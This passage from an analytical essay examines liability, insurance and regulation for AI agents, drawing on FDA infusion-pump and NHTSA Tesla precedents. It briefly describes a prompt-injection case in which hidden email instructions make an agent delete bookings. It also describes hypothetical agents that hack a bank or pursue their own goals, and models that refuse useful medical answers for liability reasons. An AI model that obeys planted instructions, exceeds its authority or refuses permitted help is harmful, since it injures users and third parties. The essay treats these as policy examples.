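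Weil concedes that courts usually require malice or recklessness for such awards and dislike large multiples of the actual harm. If the jury put the risk at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the developer would pay a tenth as much, and it is hard to see what evidence could show which figure is right. The scheme also works only if near misses happen before a catastrophe does. The Hugging Face attack suggests that near misses do happen, though the fact that it occurred does not show how close it came to catastrophe.

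### Benefits that go to other people

Ramakrishnan worries that strictly liable developers would withhold useful features. Developers do not receive all the benefits of their models, he argues, so they will provide too little if they have to bear all the costs. One of his examples is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine.

Suppose each answer is worth $12 to society but earns the developer only $2. One answer in a million contributes to a $10 million injury, so the expected harm per answer is $10. Answering is worthwhile for society, but a strictly liable developer would lose $8 per answer, so it will make the model refuse. Under negligence, the developer will let the model answer if it expects courts to consider answering reasonable.

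The economist Steven Shavell deals with the general problem in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). In his example, a firm that blasts rock causes $5,000 of harm per job and brings $1,000 of benefits to people other than its customers. Ideally the firm would pay a net $4,000 per job, which it does under strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the harm, so its prices are too low and it does too much blasting.

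Weil applies the same reasoning to AI. If AI development benefits outsiders, he argues, governments can support it with grants, tax credits and prizes. He notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars for this. He calls excusing developers from damages a poorly targeted subsidy. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he also doubts that outsiders benefit so much, because developers and their customers capture most of the benefits while third parties bear most of the risk.

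Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what the model does. A developer with a billion-dollar grant still loses $8 on every answer about medicine, so it makes the model refuse. To change that, the government would have to pay $10 for each useful answer and would need to know which answers were useful, which is much harder than paying $1,000 per blasting job. Ramakrishnan thinks such a scheme is unlikely to be enacted and might not be a good idea if it were.

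He seems right about systems that give information. But under negligence, the injured patient bears the $10 million loss whenever the developer was careful, so victims pay for a benefit that everyone else enjoys. His argument is much weaker for agents that act on their own. Society gains little from letting an agent enter bank accounts without permission, so it loses little if strict liability leads the developer to remove that ability.

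Courts may already take such differences into account. *The Domain of Torts* argues that liability rules depend on the benefit a person was seeking, with different rules for private and public benefits.

### The cost of looking for failures

A developer that tests its model for dangerous behaviour may produce evidence that is later used against it in court. Ramakrishnan explains that test results can help a victim prove causation and can show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. The same problem arises in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. He finds it more troubling for AI because society relies on developers to discover the risks, and American regulators do not require them to look, although they do require this in some other dangerous industries.

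Strict liability would solve only part of the problem, because proof of recklessness could still increase the award. Proving causation would also become more important. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a criminal used it. If it publishes the weights, victims may never find out which model the criminal used. A strictly liable developer therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though this is riskier. A developer has the same reason under negligence, but a court may also hold the risky choice against it.

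The split between misuse and malfunction probably biases the records that developers keep. If a statute excuses developers when users misbehave, a developer will want detailed records of what its users typed but not of how its model failed.

Graded scales have a similar weakness. To score an agent's autonomy, a court needs logs of what the agent decided for itself, and the developer usually holds them. In the bank example, suppose full logs would raise the share paid by a developer without the check from 30% to 60%. Keeping them would add $150,000 to its expected payments. Legislators could respond by giving the highest score to any company that cannot produce its logs, much as the EU's Product Liability Directive presumes a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence. That would be harsh on a small company that lost its records by accident, but without some such rule, a scale would reward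 developers for not keeping logs.

Ramakrishnan suggests that developers who lose a case should pay extra damages if they had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors might have to pay personally if the company had no such evaluators. He doubts this would be enough, and concludes that independent inspectors must be able to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

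Companies also have a reason to keep records of their controls, since without them they would have little to show a jury. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, and discusses how companies should document their controls.

### Misuse clauses in contracts

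Companies can change these incentives by contract. A developer's usage policy can forbid crime, unsupervised use and much else. Its contract with a business customer may also contain an indemnity, a promise to pay what the other party owes to third parties. A developer might indemnify customers for harm caused by a faulty agent but exclude those who broke the usage policy. The split between misuse and malfunction then applies between the two companies, under the developer's definition of misuse.

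Small differences in an indemnity's wording can be expensive in mixed cases. Suppose a customer leaves an agent unsupervised overnight, against the policy, and the agent does $2 million of damage to a supplier's computers, for which the developer is 80% responsible. If the developer's indemnity excludes any claim "arising from" a breach of the policy, the customer may have to bear the full $2 million. If it excludes claims only "to the extent" that the breach caused them, the customer bears $400,000. The second wording divides liability by degree, which contracts can already do without new legislation.

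Neither wording binds the supplier, who never signed the contract and can still sue both companies. But according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, limits on AI companies' liability push the remaining risk onto business customers and from them onto consumers. A large bank can demand better terms or a safer agent in return, but a small firm that accepts the standard terms online cannot, and it may also lack the money to pay a court judgment.

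### From separate triggers to blanket exclusions

Insurance policies also sort losses by cause, and cyber policies often have separate clauses for attacks by outsiders and failures of the company's own systems, sometimes with different limits. Suppose a haulage company's policy pays up to $5 million for an attack and $1 million for a system failure. Someone hides instructions in an email, the company's AI agent follows them and deletes all the bookings, and the company loses $4 million. The insurer owes $4 million if this counts as an attack but only $1 million if it counts as a system failure. Both descriptions are accurate, so the company and its insurer have reason to dispute the $3 million difference.

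The law firm Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) lists policies that may cover a loss involving AI, including cyber, property and general liability policies, and policies for professional errors by technology companies. Most were written without AI in mind, so it can be unclear whether they cover it. Fenwick, another law firm, says insurers are now making this clearer, occasionally by promising to cover AI but more often by excluding it.

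The most important exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard forms for American insurers. Its optional forms for liability policies carry a January 2026 edition date. ISO's *Exclusion – Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes cover from product liability policies for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Another form excludes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's general liability policy, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

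The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including code, which would cover nearly every modern agent. They don't distinguish between misuse and malfunction, and an insurer that excludes both has no need to. Verisk does separate the two in another document, the presentation *Liability Risks of Generative AI*, which covers the technology's flaws in one part and its use by "bad actors" in another.

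This avoids the haulage company's argument, but at the policyholder's expense. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the broadest exclusion may apply even if AI was only one contributing factor. Suppose an AI tool schedules a crane inspection too late, a foreman ignores a warning light and an injured worker claims $2 million. If the AI was 10% responsible, an exclusion in proportion to its role would leave $1.8 million covered, but under the broadest exclusion the insurer might refuse the whole claim. The old rule of contributory negligence similarly denied all compensation to victims who had been slightly careless.

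Such exclusions would also create more judgment-proof defendants. A builder with $50,000 in assets and a $5 million policy can pay most victims. Without the policy, the builder is like the poor customer in Hay and Spier's model. The exclusions matter less for stolen bank balances, which these policies would probably not cover anyway.

It is not yet clear how many businesses will lose cover. CSIS cites an April 2026 news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. It also counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026, and a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sees more such filings too. Insurers may not use every exclusion that regulators approve, and CSIS expects the effects to appear when businesses renew their policies.

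### Whether insurers could price a scale

Insurance could also make AI safer if insurers charged safer companies less. Suppose an insurer covers the developer in the bank example for the full $10 million. Before overheads and profit, the fair premium is $500,000 without the login check and $200,000 with it. The check costs $200,000 and lowers the premium by $300,000, so the developer installs it.

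This works only if the insurer can verify that the check exists and works. If it can't, and half of its customers have one, it might charge everyone $350,000. Customers then gain nothing by paying for the check, and as they stop buying it, the premium rises towards $500,000. According to CSIS, the main obstacle at present is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for or whether the claimed controls are real.

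Insurers could price coverage more easily under a scale based on what an agent is allowed to do than under one based on blame. Before a policy starts, an insurer can ask whether the agent can move money, how much it can spend and whether a person must approve its logins. An autonomy score that a court assigns after an accident comes too late to set a premium, and the insurer would also have to guess how juries will use it.

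A few insurers already do something like this. CSIS reports that Beazley asks structured questions about AI governance before offering cover, and that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. These policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, less than the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to in a single settlement and is paying from its own funds.

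Insurers also fear that many customers will have the same accident at once. If 1,000 companies each have a 2% chance of a $10 million loss, the fair premiums add up to $200 million. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims, which the premiums would roughly cover. But if all the companies use the same model and one bad update makes every agent fail, the insurer faces a 2% chance of a $10 billion bill. A detailed scale for each customer does not reduce this risk.

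CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the liability of nuclear power companies. Weil rejects that approach for AI because developers would no longer bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He would require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money of its own could not release the model. Today, that requirement might stop many releases, including safe ones, because insurers lack the data to tell which models are safe.

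Cyber insurance has a mixed record of improving security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard. CSIS agrees that insurers' requirements shaped corporate security, but says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify customers' security controls. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are sceptical that these two tools can work for AI. In a reply on the Institute for Law & AI's website, an employee of a start-up that insures AI risks asks whether insurers will spread good practices or "merely shield their policyholders from liability with legal maneuvering".

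To address the verification problem, CSIS proposes licensed independent bodies that would check companies' controls, an idea close to Ball's private certifiers. But Ball's shield against misuse lawsuits would not work well with lower premiums for safer companies. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear their own costs without liability. A developer that nobody can sue for its users' crimes has no reason to insure against them, so an insurer cannot offer it a discount for preventing them.

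## Regulators that stopped separating user error from product failure

Two American safety regulators weakened the distinction between user error and product failure before AI agents existed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety. Both expect manufacturers to guard against mistakes ordinary users are likely to make. Their records are the nearest thing to evidence on the drawbacks of giving up that distinction, although they cover careless users much better than criminals.

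### From "user error" to "use error"

When a nurse types the wrong dose into a pump, the traditional label is "user error", which implies that the nurse was at fault. Device engineers now prefer "use error", meaning an action or omission that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. This term leaves open whether the nurse, the screen or the noise on the ward was at fault. The change was gradual, and in 2010 the FDA still wrote of "user error" in a paper on infusion pumps. FDA (2014) guidance on the same pumps lists "use error" among their most frequently reported problems.

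The new term brought new duties. Under the international standard IEC 62366 and FDA guidance, manufacturers have to study how people will actually use a device, which is called human factors engineering.

But manufacturers can leave out "abnormal use" when they test usability. Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating* reports that the FDA's 2016 guidance limits the term to abuse or sabotage of the device, while the international standard includes intentional acts and omissions generally. If a nurse deliberately switches off an alarm, against the instructions, because it has sounded falsely all night, a manufacturer could probably ignore her action under the international definition but probably not under the FDA's, since she isn't trying to sabotage the device. Device regulators that stopped separating user error from product failure still separate accidental from intentional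 acts, and they disagree on where to draw that line.

### The infusion-pump initiative

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a rate that a nurse or patient programs. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps from 2005 through 2009. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) noted that the reports included more than 500 deaths. American hospitals and other healthcare settings had over two million pumps in 2006, so this was roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps, though a report does not prove that the pump caused the harm.

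Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same five years. Fourteen were in Class I, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and 70 were in the less serious Class II.

The FDA accepted that users had caused some of the events but concluded that many were related to poor design and engineering, which could cause harm directly or lead users into error. It did not estimate how many events hospitals had wrongly blamed on their staff.

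In one of its examples, pump screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A nurse who enters 154 pounds for a 70-kilogram patient, on a pump that expects kilograms, gives 2.2 times the right dose. Another pump had a software fault called "key bounce", which sometimes registered one press of the zero key as two, so that 10 became 100. Anyone reading the setting afterwards would see what looked like the nurse's typing error.

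The FDA had been dealing with such failures case by case and called this inadequate. Its draft guidance of 2010 recommended that manufacturers:

- give the FDA detailed design and engineering information before sale;
- explain how they had reduced the risks at each stage, from design to servicing and use;
- test the pump for the setting where people would use it, such as a hospital or a home.

The FDA also warned that it might withhold clearance until it had inspected the factory, and offered to check manufacturers' software code for errors. The draft recommended an assurance case report, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the pump is safe.

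### What manufacturers have to show, and what it achieved

The FDA states that its guidance is not legally binding, but ignoring it is risky because the agency decides whether a device may go on sale. The Digital Medicine Society's *Human factors considerations* traces human-factors duties to binding design rules. A manufacturer must include its human-factors work in its application if its risk analysis shows that use errors could cause serious harm.

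The manufacturer identifies the tasks in which a mistake could hurt someone, watches representative users perform them, and analyses why any errors occurred. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* has appendices on the final report, the number of test participants and the analysis of results.

Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, writes that the FDA had requested human-factors information for years without always making clear which types of device needed testing. The agency published its final guidance on 29 May 2026, sixteen years after the pump initiative. According to DiAngelo, in *Final human factors submissions guidance offers revamped documentation system*, the guidance sorts applications into three categories with different documentation. Exponent (2026) reports that the FDA's application templates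 include a section on human-factors validation from 1 August 2026.

The benefits are harder to establish. In a later version of FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the agency says it successfully carried out its planned actions, but that doesn't show that fewer patients were hurt. MedDeviceGuide, an industry website, still describes programming errors as a leading hazard in 2026. The number of reports would be a poor measure of the benefits because the FDA was also urging hospitals to report more. There seems to be no published estimate of the injuries that the new duties prevented, or of what they cost manufacturers. Without such estimates, the experience with infusion pumps doesn't prove that abandoning "user error" works, or that it is too expensive.

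### The overloaded trucks

In the 1960s General Motors (GM) sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with optional three-piece wheels, some of which collapsed. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks with campers and other heavy truck bodies. The government wanted GM to notify owners of a safety defect.

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call the Wheels case, GM argued that a part is defective only if it fails while owners are following the manufacturer's specifications. The government argued that a large number of failures is a defect, whatever the cause. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both rules.

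The court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. Normal operation includes "ordinary abuse", which is overloading or neglect that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The manufacturer has a defense if it proves "gross abuse", which it could not foresee. The court's example was a wheel that collapses under four times its specified load, when a realistic overload would be only twice the specified load. Failures from normal ageing and wear do not count.

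GM's own statements weakened its defence. Its lawyer had told the regulator that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". A plate fixed to each truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although the limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds, depending on the tyres. An owner who trusted the plate could overload the truck by up to 2,000 pounds.

The failure rate did not have to be high. Owners' sworn statements described 436 failures, and a statistician projected that the government could have documented 1,503, fewer than one in 500 of the 810,000 wheels. The court called this a significant number but still sent the case back for trial, because some of the trucks had carried far more than their limit and GM was entitled to argue gross abuse.

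The judges also said that the ordinary rules on fault and damages did not control their decision, because the statute was meant to prevent accidents. Wheels therefore widened the duty to warn owners and, after the law changed in 1974, the duty to repair defects for free. It did not make GM pay for injuries that overloading had caused.

### The Autosteer recall

NHTSA (2016) applied the Wheels definition to automated driving in a non-binding bulletin. The agency warned that a system's design may be an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but does not account for distracted drivers who have to take over again. Enforcement took longer to change. In the same year, a Tesla drove under a truck in Florida, killing its driver. NHTSA criticised the marketing of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, but closed its investigation without seeking a recall, according to AgriNews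 (2023).

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, all those with Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", although no part had broken. It also describes the driver as responsible for the car whenever Autosteer is on, and records that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but wanted to resolve the investigation.

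In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault. Among the rest, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. The agency blamed a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on drivers' attention and the trust drivers placed in it because it was easy to switch on and did much of the driving. If this is right, improving the steering but not the checks could have made misuse more common.

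Tesla's remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings, stricter checks, and a week's suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026 the update had reached 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

On the day NHTSA closed the first investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked, which it announced in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It had already found 20 crashes of the same three types as before in cars with the new software.

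| Type of crash | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Lost control on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |

The proportions are almost identical, as they would be if the update had changed little. They would also stay the same if the update had prevented half of each type of crash, and 20 crashes is a very small sample. Only the number of crashes per mile could show whether the update reduced crashes, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage.

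NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) gives other reasons for doubt. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update. Part of the remedy was a setting that most owners had to turn on themselves and could turn off, even while driving. NHTSA asked how Tesla had tested each change on human drivers, much as the FDA asks of pump manufacturers. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. Insurance Journal reported that Tesla has repeatedly said Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel.

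NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. To check whether a recall for weak protection against misuse has worked, the regulator has to find out whether millions of people behave differently, which is harder than inspecting a truck for new wheels after a wheel recall. Anyone trying to regulate AI safeguards would face the same difficulty.

### Whose job it is to prevent mistakes

In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, the blogger johnswentworth (2023) argues that "user errors" are often design problems. In one example, an aeroplane had identical levers, side by side, for the flaps and the landing gear, and pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land. Attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever helped prevent the mistake after blaming the pilots had failed to.

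He argues that with enough users, somebody is almost certain to be tired, distracted or foolish. The arithmetic supports this. If each of two million drivers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a particular mistake in a year, about 20 will make it, and the chance that nobody does is about two in a billion. He applies the same reasoning to intentional misuse, and adds that liability is not a ban. A railway that has to pay for the crops its sparks burn can keep running its trains if running them is worth more than the damage.

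He was answering a commenter who had written that making cars, ladders or knives robust to misuse "is not the manufacturer's job". The commenter called holding manufacturers liable for misuse an absurd overreach that ignores the fact that people choose how to use what they buy.

johnswentworth's argument is weakest where it moves from mistakes to crimes. The rubber wheel worked because the pilots wanted to land safely. A pilot who wanted to wreck the plane would have used it to find the right lever. Safeguards against criminals cost more and fail more often because they have to work on people who are trying to defeat them. Even if misuse is certain to happen, the manufacturer may not be able to prevent it at a reasonable cost.

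The commenter's point about agency is weak because a manufacturer's duty to expect carelessness does not take any responsibility away from careless people. The objection is stronger when it concerns the burden on careful users, who also have to put up with the extra alarms and warnings. Tesla's week-long suspension avoids some of this burden because it applies only to drivers who keep ignoring the system. An AI developer that knows its customers could do the same.

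### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The money-making agent shows how far these rules would reach.

| Version | Under the FDA's approach to testing | Under the Wheels definition |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | Probably outside the tests, as abuse | A defect only if obeying the order counts as a failure, and the developer could still argue gross abuse |
| The user only asks for money | Inside the tests | A defect if it happens more than a trivial number of times |
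| The agent pursues its own goal | An ordinary device failure | A defect if it happens more than a trivial number of times |

The middle version is again the easy one, because leaving an agent alone overnight with a vague instruction is ordinary misuse, like overloading a pickup truck.

Neither regulator's approach helps much when the user orders the hacking. Wheels does not exclude crime as such, because whether a use counts as gross abuse depends on what the manufacturer could foresee, not on the user's motives. According to ArentFox Schiff's *NHTSA Asserts Broad Authority Over New Vehicle Technologies*, NHTSA proposed in 2016 to treat some security vulnerabilities as defects before any attack had happened, because attempts to exploit them were foreseeable. It left cybersecurity out of the final bulletin but maintained that it had authority over it. But someone who hacks a car is an outsider,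 like an attacker who hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page. A user who orders a bank theft is more like a driver who rams a crowd on purpose, and in that case the car has not failed.

Pumps and cars also have a narrow purpose, so a pump manufacturer can list the risky tasks and test each one. If it watches 15 nurses, it has a 96% chance of seeing an error that one nurse in five makes, but only a 14% chance of seeing an error that one in a hundred makes. A general-purpose agent has no complete list of tasks, and its most harmful users may be one in a million. Its developer can run many thousands of simulated conversations for less than it costs to bring nurses into a laboratory, but these tests find only the kinds of misuse that somebody has thought to simulate or that turn up by chance.

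The most important difference from AI may be that GM and Tesla each remained the manufacturer throughout. If one company has built an agent on another company's model, a regulator would first have to decide which of them should fix it. Tesla could also change two million cars remotely, while a developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies.

NHTSA could also draw on hundreds of crash reports, many of which it had required manufacturers to file. California's thresholds for AI incidents would have excluded most events as small as a single car crash.

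### Whether accountability blurred

In both industries, the duty to prevent foreseeable user mistakes moved to the manufacturer, and no one had to divide it by percentage. The FDA knows which company must test a pump, and NHTSA knew which company had to change Autosteer. On this evidence, someone was still responsible for prevention after regulators stopped separating user error from product failure.

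It did not excuse drivers either. In July 2026 police in Texas charged a Tesla driver with manslaughter after his car hit a house and killed a woman, according to Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported that federal accident investigators found the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* also held the driver responsible, along with the company.

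Regulators still sometimes separate user error from product failure. In December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas for sudden acceleration because driver error was the likely cause, according to Claims Journal's *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026). The petition alleged an electronic fault, but NHTSA found no basis for that claim. Under Wheels, NHTSA could also have considered whether the design made it too easy to press the wrong pedal.

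The recall made it less clear who had been at fault in the past. Tesla agreed to it without accepting NHTSA's reasons, and gave no cause for the defect in its recall report. NHTSA could therefore get two million cars updated without first proving in court that Tesla was to blame, but the people injured in the earlier crashes still had to prove it themselves.

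## Graded scales and how consistently people can apply them

The FDA and NHTSA widened manufacturers' duties without using scores. Most proposals for graded liability need them, because how much someone pays depends on a judgment of how autonomous the system was or how well its developer could have foreseen the harm. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several such scales since 2017. There is much less evidence on whether two people would give the same incident the same score, and the results of the best experiment so far are not very encouraging.

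### The European Parliament's sliding scale

In its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (February 2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose liability rules for robots and AI. Under paragraph 56, the liability of the responsible parties should be proportional to "the actual level of instructions given to the robot" and to its autonomy. The more autonomous the robot, and the longer its training, the more responsible its trainer would be.

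The resolution describes existing law as a version of the split between malfunction and misuse, in which the producer is liable for a malfunction and the user is liable for behaviour that leads to harm. Parliament thought these rules would fail once robots made their own decisions, because victims would not know who had to compensate them.

Under paragraph 56, a high autonomy score increases the trainer's responsibility. This partly answers the worry that every defendant would use the machine's autonomy as an excuse. The paragraph also states that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

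Paragraph 56 is hard to apply to an AI agent, though. The word "trainer" best fits an owner who teaches a robot to do a job. With a language model, the developer does nearly all the training and the user writes the instructions. When the user orders the money-making agent to hack a bank, the instructions are detailed and the agent may also be highly autonomous. The instructions are a reason to make the user pay and the autonomy is a reason to make the developer pay, but paragraph 56 has no rule for weighing the two.

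The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. It was only a request to the Commission. Most of the opposition concerned a different paragraph, in which Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause.

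More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics objected to the idea in an open letter, Euronews (2018) reported. They called it "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and said it could breach human rights law. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote the letter, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). The signatories also accused Parliament of a superficial understanding of how unpredictable robots are and how much they can teach themselves, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. Gizmodo raised the more practical worry that the makers and owners of a robot person might escape liability, just as company law protects a company's individual owners.

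According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies then saw no need for a new legal personality for "electronic persons" and recommended strict liability for AI that creates increased risks, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The sliding scale did not become law either, and damages under the EU's new Product Liability Directive do not rise with a product's autonomy.

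### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy more precisely than Parliament did, as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
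| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off, but cannot steer it |

On this view, autonomy is a design decision and does not simply follow from the agent's capability. A developer could sell the same money-making agent at level 4, where it must get approval before each bank login, or at level 5. This is useful for the law because it is easier to hold a company responsible for a decision than for a property that emerged in training.

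Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates". The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it acts at or below a stated level of autonomy, and the body would test that claim. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the required success rate, it is at level 5. If it falls short, a human or AI assistant helps, at first only by approving or rejecting steps and later by giving advice, until the agent succeeds. A change to the agent's tools or environment would require a new certificate.

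The test seems to measure competence as well as autonomy. An incompetent agent that its developer built to run alone would fail the unaided round and might not count as level 5, even though nobody supervises it. The definition of a user also has a loophole, because it includes other AI systems. An agent that takes every step on another agent's orders would be at level 1 even if no human was watching either one, so a statute would have to specify a human user.

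A more basic limit is that the level describes the product rather than the incident. The same level 4 agent could appear in all three versions of the bank story, so its level cannot show whether the user ordered the theft. The level is better suited to deciding what a developer must do before release, but even there a difference of one level may mean little. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval, and that users who lose interest may approve everything.

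Other researchers number the levels differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways to measure autonomy: by the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. A partnership between a person and an AI system is level 3 on the scale based on the agent's role, but level 2 on Feng's. A law that said "level 3 and above" without naming the scale would therefore be ambiguous. In *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), the same system can have different levels in different tasks, depending on how much authority each task requires.

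These problems may be solvable. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng's levels, cites the engineering standard for levels of driving automation as a scale that regulation already relies on. But a car has one main task, while the same AI agent may book flights and move money.

### A balancing test for autonomous machines

Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, a comment in the George Mason Law Review, sorts machines on two dimensions. One is whether the machine contains AI. The other is whether the AI is "automated", meaning that it carries out programmed instructions, or "autonomous", meaning that it acts on its own judgment and learns from its surroundings. She would leave simple machines and automated AI to ordinary tort law. If an autonomous system's own judgment caused the harm, the court would weigh four factors:

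- whether the manufacturer or the user could have foreseen the harm;
- what precautions each of them took;
- how long each had control of the system, and how much each trained it;
- what risks are customary in that industry and place.

In Shrestha's main example, an AI doctor has worked in a hospital for twenty years with a perfect record when it gives a patient in a coma a fatal overdose. The manufacturer has updated it only once, ten years earlier. The hospital knows that the AI gives drugs to such patients and could have required a human doctor's approval. Shrestha thinks most of the factors would count against the hospital. If the overdose had happened a few weeks after delivery, the time factor would count against the manufacturer instead.

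Both of her dimensions are yes-or-no categories, so a court must make a binary decision before any grading begins. That decision is hard to make for language models. No programmer wrote the model's answers, which suggests autonomy, but the model may learn nothing after its release, which suggests the opposite. The time factor also works badly for language models because it would nearly always count against the developer, who may have trained the model for months while the user typed for ten minutes.

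Shrestha replies to the objection that a balancing test makes the law less certain. She argues that a fixed rule against one party would give the other little reason to be careful, while under her test both parties know that precautions will help them in court. This argument is still good, though ordinary negligence law has the same advantage. She also argues that the extra cost would be small because autonomous AI is rare, but this is out of date, since companies now sell agents that plan and act for hours by themselves.

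### What a one-point error costs

A law can use a score as a threshold, as the basis for a payment that rises along the scale, or as one factor among many. The choice affects what happens when someone gets the score wrong. Suppose an AI agent steals $1 million and a court rates its autonomy one point too high on a scale from 0 to 10.

| How the law uses the score | Extra amount the developer owes |
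|---|---|
| Threshold: the developer pays everything from 7 upwards and nothing below | $1 million if the correct score is 6, otherwise nothing |
| Rising payment: 10% of the loss for each point | $100,000 |
| One of four equally weighted factors | $25,000 |

If the correct scores are spread evenly from 0 to 9, the average error is $100,000 under both the threshold and the rising payment. Under the threshold, the whole error falls on one defendant in ten, while the rising payment spreads it over all of them. Using four factors does not remove the problem, because the court can misjudge the other three too. If all four scores are a point too high, the developer again owes an extra $100,000, although in practice some errors would cancel out.

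The threshold keeps easy cases shorter than the rising payment does. Under the threshold, a developer whose agent clearly scores about 2 has no reason to argue over whether the score should be 2 or 3. Under the rising payment, that one-point difference is worth $100,000 to each side, so each may hire an expert to argue about it.

### Precise rules and later judgments

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) helps assess the usual complaint that grading makes the law vague. It distinguishes rules, such as a speed limit, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, such as "drive reasonably", whose content courts largely decide afterwards. A rule usually costs more to write because the problem has to be studied first, but a standard costs more each time a lawyer has to predict how it will apply or a court has to apply it. Rules are therefore more economical when similar cases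 are common.

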